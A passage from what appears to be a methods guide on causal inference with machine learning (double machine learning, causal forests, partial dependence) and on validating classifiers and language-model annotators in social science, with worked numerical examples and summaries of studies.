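2. Set one fold aside. On the other four, train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X.
3. Apply both models to the fold set aside, and subtract each prediction from the actual value to get a residual.
4. Repeat until every pupil has a residual for Y and a residual for D.
5. Regress the first set of residuals on the second:

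θ̂ = Σ (Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Xᵢ))(Dᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Dᵢ − r̂(Xᵢ))²

Here ℓ̂ is the model that predicts Y, and r̂ is the model that predicts D.

In an invented example of 1,000 pupils, half care for a sick relative, and X is whether a pupil is a carer. Accurate models would predict an 80% chance of long absence and a 29% risk of dropout for carers, compared with 20% and 6% for other pupils.

| Pupils | Number | Residual for long absence | Average residual for dropout |
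|---|---|---|---|
| Carers, many absences | 400 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01 |
| Carers, few absences | 100 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.25 − 0.29 = −0.04 |
| Others, many absences | 100 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 |
| Others, few absences | 400 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01 |

In every row, the dropout residual is 5% of the absence residual, so θ is 0.05. This matches the true effect of 5 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison gave 17. A carer who misses many days has little weight in the estimate because her absence was easy to predict, which makes her residual small. The pupils with the most weight are those whose attendance differs most from what X predicts.

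Flexible models usually pull their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting. This can bias the estimate if a researcher models only g(X), subtracts it from the outcome and looks at what remains for pupils with many absences. In the example, g(X) is the dropout risk without long absence, 25% for carers and 5% for others. If the model predicts 24% and 6% instead, the estimated effect is 5.6 points. If both models in the five-step method are pulled towards the average by the same proportion, the estimate is 5.2. Halving the pull would halve the error from modelling only g(X) but reduce the five-step method's error to about a quarter, because that error depends on the product of small errors.

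The folds are needed because a model partly memorises the outcomes of the pupils it was trained on, which distorts their residuals. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a related design in which the true effect was zero. Without folds, estimates using boosted trees had an average error of 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With folds, the average error was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

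Results also depend on how the data are randomly divided into folds. When Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much hospital admission raised one group's medical spending, five divisions gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486. They advise repeating the procedure and reporting the median.

### What the researcher has to assume

The method assumes no unmeasured confounding, which means that X captures every common cause of D and Y. If the records did not show who was a carer, the estimate in the example would be 17 points whichever algorithm was used. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) stresses that researchers cannot test this assumption directly with their data and have to defend it with theory and knowledge of the subject.

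It also assumes overlap, meaning that pupils of every kind have some chance of many absences and some chance of few:

0 < Pr(D = 1 | X) < 1

If every carer missed 20 days or more, the data would contain no carers with good attendance for comparison. A model that predicted absence perfectly would leave no residuals to analyse. Researchers can check for overlap by plotting the predicted probabilities.

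Finally, the two models must predict well enough. A common benchmark is that their errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, so 16 times as many pupils should more than halve the errors. According to Ahrens and colleagues, no known method achieves this for an arbitrary function of many features. Researchers therefore have to assume that the real relationship is simpler.

The choice of algorithm can therefore matter a great deal. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of Amazon MTurk, a website where employers post small tasks. The study measured how much faster workers take up a task when it pays more. If workers hardly respond to pay, employers have the power to pay little. Well-paid tasks may be harder, so X included the task descriptions, which a language model had converted into numbers.

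Twelve algorithms applied to 258,352 tasks gave estimates of θ ranging from −3.9 to 2.1. Both extremes came from neural networks that explained about 1% of the held-out variance in how long tasks took to fill, and their standard errors were above 3. Three boosted tree models explained about 85% of that variance and gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06, meaning that 10% more pay shortens the wait by about half a percent. The accuracy of the boosted trees is a good reason to prefer them, but it isn't evidence that the descriptions capture everything that makes a task both well paid and slow to fill.

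### Controls that are consequences

Putting every available variable into X and letting the algorithm choose can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose X includes failed courses, and pupils fail courses because they missed lessons. Adjusting for failed courses then removes the part of the effect of absence that runs through them. The remaining estimate is at best a direct effect, and the researcher may report that absence does little harm because the adjustment has removed most of the harm from the estimate.

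The estimate can be biased as well as incomplete. For example, unrecorded trouble at home might cause pupils both to fail courses and to leave school. Among pupils who failed, those who attended regularly are more likely to have had trouble at home, since they must have failed for some reason other than absence. They therefore drop out more than their attendance would suggest, which makes absence look less harmful than it is.

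Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, simulated this situation with 100 candidate controls and a true direct effect of 1. One bad control of this kind biased the estimate by 13%, and ten biased it by 53%. The algorithm tends to select bad controls because they predict D or Y well.

Controlling only for variables measured before D can still bias the estimate. Membership of a school club might depend on a pupil's health, which also affects absence, and on her ambition, which also keeps her in school. If health and ambition are not measured, adjusting for membership links absence to ambition and creates a bias, even though membership affects nothing. In the simulations, one control of this type caused a bias of about 5%.

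Hünermund and colleagues also looked at the pay gap between American men and women. An earlier study had deliberately left out marital status, because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues made marital status available to the algorithm, the algorithm selected it in all six survey years, and the estimated gap for 2011 rose from about 12.7% to 15.0%. Nobody knows the true gap. Calling marital status a bad control is itself a causal assumption, so the data could not be used to decide whether to include it.

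### Effects that differ between people

The equation for double machine learning has one θ for everybody. Causal forests, which Wager and Athey introduced in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015), estimate how an effect varies with people's features:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the invented experiment where 50 of 100 schools text parents about every absence, τ(x) is the average effect of the texts on pupils with features x. The standard causal forest, as described in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024), first computes residuals for Y and D, much as in double machine learning, and then grows thousands of trees. The splits in these trees are chosen to separate pupils for whom the texts have large effects from those for whom they have small effects, whereas an ordinary tree separates pupils at high risk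 from those at low risk.

Each tree typically uses half of its pupils to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. Otherwise, a split that happened to separate lucky pupils from unlucky ones would look like a difference in effects. To estimate the effect for one pupil, the forest regresses outcome residuals on treatment residuals, giving the most weight to others who often end up in the same final group as that pupil.

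Suppose the forest splits on free school meals, and the texts reduce dropout by 4 points among pupils who get them and 1 point among the rest. Both effects are credible because the experimenters chose schools at random, but they did not assign free meals at random. Pupils who get free meals may more often have parents who work nights and do not know when their children miss school. If that is why the texts help, giving free meals to more pupils would not make the texts work better.

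A claim that free meals change the effect of the texts has its own estimand. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026), which applies a framework by Bansak, writes it as the average of

[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

where the first number in each bracket stands for the texts and the second for free meals. Bansak's paper, *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017), shows that this takes the same kind of assumption as an ordinary observational study. Pupils with and without free meals must be comparable once the researcher has adjusted for other features. A school that only wants to know which parents to text can use the split without that assumption.

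Many researchers rank features by how often the forest splits on them, giving more weight to splits near the top of a tree. Rehill calls this ranking a heuristic and warns that correlated features share the splits. Bénard and Josse (2023), in *Variable importance for causal forests*, propose removing each feature in turn and retraining the forest, with a correction for features that also confound the effect. This better measures how much a feature helps predict differences in effects, but it does not show what causes those differences.

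Without an experiment, a causal forest also needs the assumptions of double machine learning. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of the euro, notes that the method cannot create the outside variation that a causal claim needs. Rehill reviewed 133 applied papers, of which 72 relied on adjusting for observed variables. Only 23 of the 133 reported a check of overlap, and only 18 reported a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, such as on an outcome from before the treatment.

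### When a partial dependence curve shows an effect

A partial dependence curve can sometimes be read causally. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as one the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data. Suppose a perfect model predicts dropout from absences and caring responsibilities, which half the students have. If the researcher sets every student to many absences, the average prediction is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. With few absences, it is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%. The difference of 5 percentage points is the true effect of absences on dropout.

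The reading is valid if the model's other features meet Pearl's "back-door" criterion, which has two conditions:

- None of them is a consequence of the feature of interest.
- Together, they block every back-door path. Such a path links the feature to the outcome through something that influences the feature, as caring links absence to dropout.

The researcher has to supply a causal diagram to judge this, since the model cannot. Zhao and Hastie also require a model that predicts well and a suitable plot, which must average over everyone's other features, as ordinary partial dependence does. The conditional curve that Laura used for school grades answers her question about association, but as a causal estimate it would mix in the effects of studying hard.

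Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features block all the back-door paths. In the curves, pollution appeared to make little difference to prices until it reached a fairly high level, where prices fell sharply. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or something they could not measure caused the fall.

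The first condition fails for distance from the city's job centres. In the raw data, houses further out cost more, but with the other features held fixed, the model predicted lower prices at greater distances. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay to live near work, but that central areas have other drawbacks, such as crime, which may result from the location. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves more generally that a partial dependence curve shows a feature's effect with its consequences held at their old values, and so leaves out any effect that runs through them.

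Zhao and Hastie do not want these plots to replace experiments or carefully designed observational studies. Double machine learning also has a practical advantage when both conditions hold, because a curve taken directly from a predictive model has the same bias towards the average as the model.

### Experiments on punishment

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by setting the features themselves. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, which Duncan Watts co-authored, did this on a large scale. In each round of the game, every player receives 20 coins and decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the coins. In some games, players can also pay to punish others by taking away their coins.

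The researchers varied 14 parameters, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They had 7,100 people play under 360 conditions, which came in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. They trained their models on a first wave of 160 pairs, spread evenly over the possible designs. They then tested the models on a second wave of 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 groups in each condition.

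Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the coins in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But punishing costs both sides money, and average earnings fell. In the second wave, punishment's effect on the study's measure of group earnings ranged from a 44% loss in one design to a 29% gain in another.

The models predicted how well groups would do with punishment, given the design and the result of the matching games without it. The best model, a linear one with interactions between pairs of parameters, explained 53% of the variance across the new designs. The average forecast of 53 experts explained 2%, and that of 500 laypeople explained 5%. No individual expert or layperson did better than the model. However, with only 20 test designs, the 95% interval for the model's advantage over the experts' average just includes zero.

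The researchers then applied permutation importance and SHAP to this model.

| Parameter | Increase in error after shuffling | Influence on predictions, from SHAP and the model's interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises them consistently |
| Coins start in the fund instead of with the player | 18% | Raises them if players can contribute any amount, lowers them if they must give all or nothing |
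| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Raises them only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Raises them consistently |

The harm a punishment did relative to its cost had almost no importance. The researchers suggest that this ratio may really matter little, or that the model may have overfitted this parameter in the first wave.

Because players did not choose their games, these results are much more informative than a ranking from survey data. The second wave set each parameter independently, so shuffling one parameter's values produces games that the researchers could have run, rather than impossible cases such as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example. Even a simple comparison of average earnings with and without chat would estimate the causal effect of chat on earnings.

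The importance score of 60% is not such an estimate. Like any importance score, it depends on the cases in the study, here games with 2 to 20 players and up to 30 rounds. The model's inputs also include earnings in the matching game without punishment, which the design itself affects. In the first wave, these earnings usually came from a single group, so they were noisy. If chat helps groups whether or not they can punish, the model may use it to compensate for the noise, making chat seem more important to the success of punishment than it is. Directly comparing the effect of punishment in games with and without chat would avoid this problem. The researchers registered the test designs in advance but describe the importance analysis as exploratory.

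### From an effect to a mechanism

An estimate that long absence raises dropout by 5 percentage points does not show how absence causes dropout. Pupils may fall behind in their courses, lose touch with friends or feel that the school has given up on them. Extra lessons would help with the first problem but might not help with the others.

Many social scientists treat differences in an effect between groups as evidence about the mechanism behind it. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, Fu and Slough (2024) found 125 articles that reported such differences in the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals, and 82% of them used the differences in this way. In one experiment in the Philippines, a programme that connected villages to state services made village leaders about 10 percentage points more likely to report COVID risks to the government. The effect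 was larger among leaders who had doubted the government's capacity, and the researchers concluded that the programme worked by changing leaders' beliefs about that capacity.

Fu and Slough show that this reasoning holds only if the leaders' initial doubts do not change the effect through any other mechanism, an assumption researchers rarely state. It might fail if, for instance, doubtful leaders also knew fewer officials and the programme simply taught them whom to call.

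The assumption is not always enough, because many outcomes are decisions. Suppose the texts to parents reduce every pupil's wish to leave by the same amount, and a pupil leaves once that wish passes a certain level. The texts change the decision only for pupils who were just above that level. If pupils whose parents work nights are more likely to be just above it, the texts will prevent more dropout in that group, even if they don't work by telling parents something new.

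Finding no difference between groups doesn't rule out a mechanism either. The mechanism may work equally well for everyone, or the researcher may have compared the wrong groups.

Researchers can test a suspected step more directly by intervening on it. Some schools could text parents about absences while others send equally frequent texts with general school news. If only the texts about absences reduce dropout, the information probably matters more than the attention from the school. Yamagishi's experiments on group loyalty used the same approach, changing what participants knew about each other. Researchers can also measure the step, for example by asking parents how many days their children missed, but parents who know may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect dropout. Interviews can reveal steps that nobody thought to measure.

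A mechanism of this kind remains to be tested in the punishment experiments. Longer games made punishment more effective when players could chat, but less so when they could see each other's earnings and penalties. The researchers suggest that players may become discouraged when they see free riders earning more, or may hold back for fear of retaliation, but they state that their experiment cannot identify the mechanism. Another of the 14 parameters was whether players learned who punished them. If fear of retaliation is responsible, seeing others' results should reduce the effectiveness of punishment less when punishers are anonymous. By Fu and Slough's argument, this result would be good evidence only if anonymity does not also change how players feel about free riders.

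## Justifying a classifier that measures a concept

School records show whether pupils left, but not whether they had lost interest in school first. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 essays in which pupils describe their school life, and trains a classifier to label each essay as showing disengagement or not. She then compares the labels across types of school, or uses them as the outcome in a causal analysis. Any systematic error in the labels will carry over into her conclusions about pupils. She therefore has to treat the classifier as a measuring instrument and show that it measures disengagement rather than something that often accompanies it, such as sadness.

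### Defining the concept

"Disengagement" might mean finding lessons dull, not doing the work or feeling out of place at school. No algorithm can choose among these meanings. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, argue that researchers need social theory to make such choices. They use the term to mean scientifically defined concepts, such as race, class and family, and what researchers have established about their causes and consequences. For example, if people are Republicans because they identify with other Republicans, a researcher inferring party affiliation from tweets should look at whose side a person takes in a dispute. Policy positions could be misleading, since Donald Trump ran as a Republican while supporting public health care and criticising the Iraq war.

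A good definition also helps human coders agree. When Joseph and colleagues asked people to mark the social identities mentioned in tweets, the results were unreliable even after the coders had discussed the task. Quality improved significantly when the team adopted a definition from sociology's affect control theory. They also began using annotations by specialists in that theory, so the definition may not account for all of the improvement.

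The researcher writes her definition into a codebook, a set of rules and examples for coders. It might count "I've stopped handing in homework" as disengaged and "I hate Mondays" as not, and it has to settle what to do with a pupil who misses school to look after her mother. Two people then code the same essays separately. Raw agreement is a poor test of their work, because two coders who each marked a random 5% of essays would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

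α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The random coders would score about 0, while perfect agreement gives 1.

High agreement may depend on training that the codebook does not record. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about the outcomes of European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A language model also has only the codebook to work from.

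Many researchers who use language models to measure a concept don't define it for the model. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. In 29 of those tasks, the researchers only named the concept in a word or short phrase. In one, they simply asked the model whether a post was offensive. The result then depends on the model's own meaning of the term, which nobody can trace to a scholarly tradition or an identifiable group of people.

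Supplying a definition may not fully solve this. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez 2026) investigates whether models follow human definitions or their own. Tai and Li cite work by the same team in which a model's existing ideas limited how far a written definition could steer it. Even so, the researcher needs a precise definition to check the labels against.

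### Testing the labels by group and period

The researcher next hand-codes a random sample of essays that were not used to train the classifier or refine the prompt, and compares her labels with the classifier's. She needs to know at least the classifier's sensitivity (the share of disengaged essays it finds) and specificity (the share of other essays it leaves out). She should calculate both for every group and period she plans to compare, because a classifier with good overall rates can still work badly for one group.

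Validating a classifier takes more hand-coding than many researchers do. Desai and colleagues mention a validation sample of 50 posts from a collection of 68,000. If 4% of the posts expressed the concept, the sample would contain about two such posts, far too few to estimate sensitivity. A researcher can code a larger share of the texts the classifier flags, as long as she knows each text's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

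Researchers can use theory to decide which groups to check a classifier on. Radford and Joseph describe tools that identify the language of a text and perform well on many collections, but often fail to recognise African-American English as English in social media posts. Researchers had used one such tool to discard non-English tweets, and so removed Black Americans' tweets more often than white Americans'. Linguists already knew that African-American English is a distinct dialect and that it matters to how people present themselves online. A researcher familiar with that work could have tested the tool on the dialect before discarding any tweets.

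Researchers need to take the same care when they apply a classifier to a different period. Radford and Joseph cite evidence that the parties' speeches in the US Congress have only been distinguishable since 1980. A classifier trained to detect party from recent speeches could perform badly on speeches from 1950 either because it doesn't work on older speeches or because the parties spoke alike then, and a researcher might mistake one explanation for the other.

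Agreement with human coders is only one kind of evidence. Desai and colleagues also recommend checking whether the labels relate to other measures as theory predicts, and whether the classifier confuses the concept with a similar one. For disengagement, the researcher could collect essays by pupils who are unhappy but work hard, and count how many the classifier flags as disengaged. Few researchers run these checks. Of the 50 tasks, eight had no reported validation, and most of the others had only one kind.

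### Validating a classifier without understanding it

Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart take what they call an agnostic approach to machine learning in social science. They say researchers use it to discover concepts, measure how common they are, estimate causal effects and make predictions, and they judge a method by how well it performs the task. On this view, validating a model for its task matters more than understanding it, and researchers need not believe that the model describes how pupils really write essays.

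Researchers already accept the work of human coders because they can check it, even though nobody can inspect what happens in a coder's head. A classifier whose rules people can read also needs checking. For example, one that counted the word "bored" would flag a pupil who writes that she is never bored.

The argument against relying on validation alone is that a classifier may score well by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the concept in the available texts but is not part of it. Suppose that in the training essays, disengagement is more common among pupils at vocational schools, who also often mention the workshop. The classifier may learn to treat "workshop" as a sign of disengagement, and it would still do well on held-out essays from the same set of schools.

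Whether the shortcut matters depends on how the researcher uses the labels. If she wants only the share of disengaged essays in her collection, and her hand-coded sample is a random draw from it, the sample will contain the shortcut's mistakes in their true proportion, so she can correct for them without knowing their cause. But the error rates may change if she applies the classifier to another country's essays, where "workshop" may have nothing to do with disengagement. The shortcut would also distort a comparison of vocational and academic schools, because the classifier would partly be detecting school type.

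Testing by type of school would also reveal that problem, because specificity would be lower in the vocational schools. The agnostic position therefore still holds despite the objection when the validation covers the right groups, and knowing how the classifier works is one way to identify them.

### Exposing a shortcut

The researcher can reasonably start by computing attributions for the words in a few thousand essays and listing the words with the largest average values. If "workshop" is near the top, the classifier may be relying on it. She should not conclude this from attributions alone, since Bilodeau and colleagues showed that common attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to a change in its input.

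A researcher can test whether a classifier of pupils' disengagement relies on the word "workshop" by replacing it with "classroom" in 200 essays and running the classifier again. She also makes a harmless change, such as turning "Tuesday" into "Thursday", to see how often labels change when they shouldn't. If the first edit changes 60 labels and the second changes 4, the classifier relies on the word. Human coders should read a sample of the edited essays to confirm that disengagement has not changed. They should also check that the essays still sound like a pupil's writing, because otherwise the test, like shuffling features, may show only how the classifier handles unrealistic input.

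This method finds only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for. Radford and Joseph argue that social theory tells researchers what to look at in a model, which goes beyond the technical question of how to look at it. Their example is racial bias in image classifiers, where research distinguishes bias based on skin tone from bias based on cultural cues such as clothing and hairstyle. A researcher could edit photographs to change only a person's skin tone, then only the clothes and hair. Sensitivity to skin tone might come from having too few people with that tone in the training images, while sensitivity to clothing might reflect the norms of the people who produced or labelled the images. A heat map that highlighted the whole person would fit either explanation.

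Theory is most useful when researchers apply it before seeing the results. Radford and Joseph warn that people who start from a model's output tend to produce "folk theory", an explanation that merely seems to make sense. They prefer the approach of David Bamman and colleagues, who tested a model of characters in novels against hypotheses that two particular characters resemble each other more than either resembles a third.

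A language model may take a different kind of shortcut, responding to the name of a category and ignoring its definition. Tai and Li check for this by replacing the names with codes such as L001 and leaving the definitions unchanged. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, accuracy for the category "Other" was higher with the real name, so the name helped the model and had not caused its errors. In the summit codebook, the names made little difference.

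The validation texts and their published labels may also have been in the model's training data. Desai and colleagues cite researchers who checked whether their validation data appeared in a large public collection of web pages of the kind used for training. A newly hand-coded sample avoids this problem.

### How errors create a false difference

Suppose the shortcut makes the classifier less specific in vocational schools, but in both types of school 20% of pupils are disengaged and the classifier finds 80% of them.

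| For every 1,000 essays | Vocational schools | Academic schools |
|---|---|---|
| Truly disengaged | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled disengaged (sensitivity 80%) | 160 | 160 |
| Not disengaged | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongly labelled disengaged | 80 (specificity 90%) | 40 (specificity 95%) |
| Total labelled disengaged | 240 | 200 |
| Measured prevalence | 24% | 20% |

The classifier labels 90% of all essays correctly, yet it produces a difference of 4 percentage points between the types of school where none exists. With 50,000 essays from each type, that difference would be highly statistically significant. The figure for academic schools is correct only because 40 missed pupils and 40 false alarms happen to cancel out.

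In general,

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For vocational schools, this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%. For academic schools, it is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%, so the false difference between the two is gone.

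The correction works only with separate error rates for each group. If the researcher used the average specificity of 92.5% for both, she would get 22.8% and 17.2%, and the false difference would grow to about 5.5 points. She also has to estimate the rates from a limited sample. If she used 100 vocational essays that are not disengaged, she could easily find a specificity of 87% or 93% instead of 90%, which would give a corrected prevalence of 16% or 23%.

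Errors that are equally common in both groups are less dangerous. They multiply a true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a difference of 10 points would appear as 7. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of 10,000 patients. The task was to find side effects of a drug in medical notes, and the drug's true logistic regression coefficient was 1.

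| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate coders did more harm, in opposite directions. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate this, so the simulation does not show how often real classifiers behave this way.

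### Correcting estimates with a hand-coded sample

Error rates for two groups are easy to handle, but a regression may involve many groups and continuous variables. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), corrects the labels instead. The researcher selects essays for hand-coding at random, with a known probability πᵢ for each essay. In a simple version, she replaces each label with

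Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

Ŷᵢ is the classifier's label, Yᵢ is the human coder's label, and Rᵢ is 1 if a person coded the essay and 0 otherwise. She then uses Ỹ as the outcome in her regression.

Suppose she codes 200 of the 1,000 vocational essays, so π is 0.2, and the sample has the same proportions as the table, with 8 disengaged essays that the classifier missed and 16 false alarms. The label changes from 0 to 5 for each missed essay and from 1 to −4 for each false alarm. All other labels stay the same. The total falls from 240 to 240 + 8 × 5 − 16 × 5 = 200, or 20% of the essays. In the academic sample, 8 misses and 8 false alarms cancel out, so the total stays at 200. A label of −4 means nothing for an individual pupil, but each hand-coded essay represents five, so the average is right however biased the classifier is.

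Prediction-powered inference follows the same logic. For a simple share, the estimate is

average label from the classifier + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the hand-coded sample

which gives 24% + (8 − 16) / 200 = 20%. As *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains, both methods allow reliable inference from imperfect measurements because human labels anchor them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates software for each, the packages ppi_py and dsl.

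The researcher could also use only the 200 human labels. In a very large collection, the estimated vocational share would then have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the corrected estimate. Adding the classifier's labels therefore improves precision about as much as hand-coding 70 more essays. If the classifier were right 97% of the time, with misses and false alarms equally common, its labels would improve precision as much as hand-coding nearly 900 more. This may help explain why Desai and colleagues say that such corrections usually bring small improvements.

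Researchers can get more precise estimates from the same sample with confidence-driven inference, a related method that adjusts the weight given to the classifier's labels and has people code more of the texts it is likely to get wrong. In the example with 200 essays, the best weight alone would raise the gain from about 70 essays to 150. *Beyond Hard Labels* reports that keeping a language model's probability for every category, instead of only its most likely label, also affects precision.

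*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts code 5 to 10% of the collection. A percentage is a rough guide at best, because precision depends mainly on the number of hand-coded texts. Five percent of 2,000 essays is 100, which will often be too few, while 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than most projects need.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 classification tasks with labels from language models. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But any mistakes in the human labels carry over into its estimates. The method is also designed for analyses in which text supplies the outcome, and it does not directly cover text used as a predictor, decisions about individual documents, or populations other than the one sampled.

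### Language models as coders

A researcher can prompt a language model to label 100,000 essays without training anything. If she rewrites the prompt or switches models, she gets different labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. The name refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, but the errors can also arise by accident.

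The team took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with a model's labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one of the two tests found a significant difference, or if the differences had opposite signs.

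Conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. High accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions, since one task had an F1 score of 0.93 and a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk was also no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed more.

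A dishonest researcher could have chosen among the models and prompts to produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, hide 98% of the real differences, or reverse 68% of them.

The 31% figure should be treated with some caution. Errors were most common when results were close to the 5% significance threshold, where a few changed labels can decide the outcome, so part of the problem lies in significance tests. But strong results were sometimes wrong too. The study compared the models with several kinds of random error but not with a second team of human coders, whose conclusions would also have differed from the first team's at times. The models it tested are now old, and the more capable ones did better, so current models may well carry less risk.

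Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 remedies. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30 to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model reduced them to about 10%, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. Both correction methods missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

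This is consistent with Egami and colleagues' results. Their intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but intervals based on a small hand-coded sample are wide, so they often include zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest the uncorrected mixture for researchers who worry most about missing a real difference. That seems risky, because about a third of the comparisons with no real difference would then appear to show one.

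Yang and Wang (2026) show the same problem in two published studies. One was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, which found an effect of 0.44 using trained raters' scores of pupils' essays. When Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays, the estimated effects were all positive but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the largest effect. The other study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it.

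A model's errors can also lean consistently in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes some models as lenient, which makes online discussion look safer than it is, and others as tending to assign neutral labels, which makes public opinion look less polarised than it is. Switching models halfway through a project could therefore reverse a conclusion.

When a model disagrees with the human label, the error may lie in the label or the codebook. Tai and Li review five to ten examples of each common error and ask whether the codebook clearly supports the model's label, the human label or neither. In the codebook on Pakistan, the entry for assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification also covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added the targeting condition to the clarification and defined "Other" more clearly. On new texts, the F1 score for "Other"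 rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

They did not revise the codebook for another weak category because human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Changing the codebook to match those labels might have raised the score without improving the measurement. Some revisions helped only one model. One change to the summit codebook improved Gemma's labels but made Llama's worse, so researchers have to test a revised codebook with the model they will use.

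*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers prevent deliberate manipulation by registering their prompt and analysis in advance, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Researchers cannot tune a prompt to a model that does not exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. The other was to judge which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, where the later day should have been the correct answer half the time.

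Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false result on one model did not produce it on the next. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven did not. The threshold for a false result in the diary task was only 53%, while significance with 100 pairs would have required 59%, so some of these results were small deviations that might have vanished anyway. The method also does nothing about errors that successive models share, so the researcher still needs a hand-coded sample.

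### A language model's stated reasons

Researchers can ask a language model to give a reason for each label. It might label a pupil's essay as disengaged and add that the pupil shows little interest in learning. These reasons usually sound sensible, but they are not evidence of what produced the label.

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. If it gives the label before the reason, the reason can't have influenced the label. The model is generating a justification that fits the essay and the label. A researcher can test this by giving the model the same essay with the opposite label and asking for a reason. If that reason is equally convincing, the model's reasons are weak evidence of why it chose its original label.

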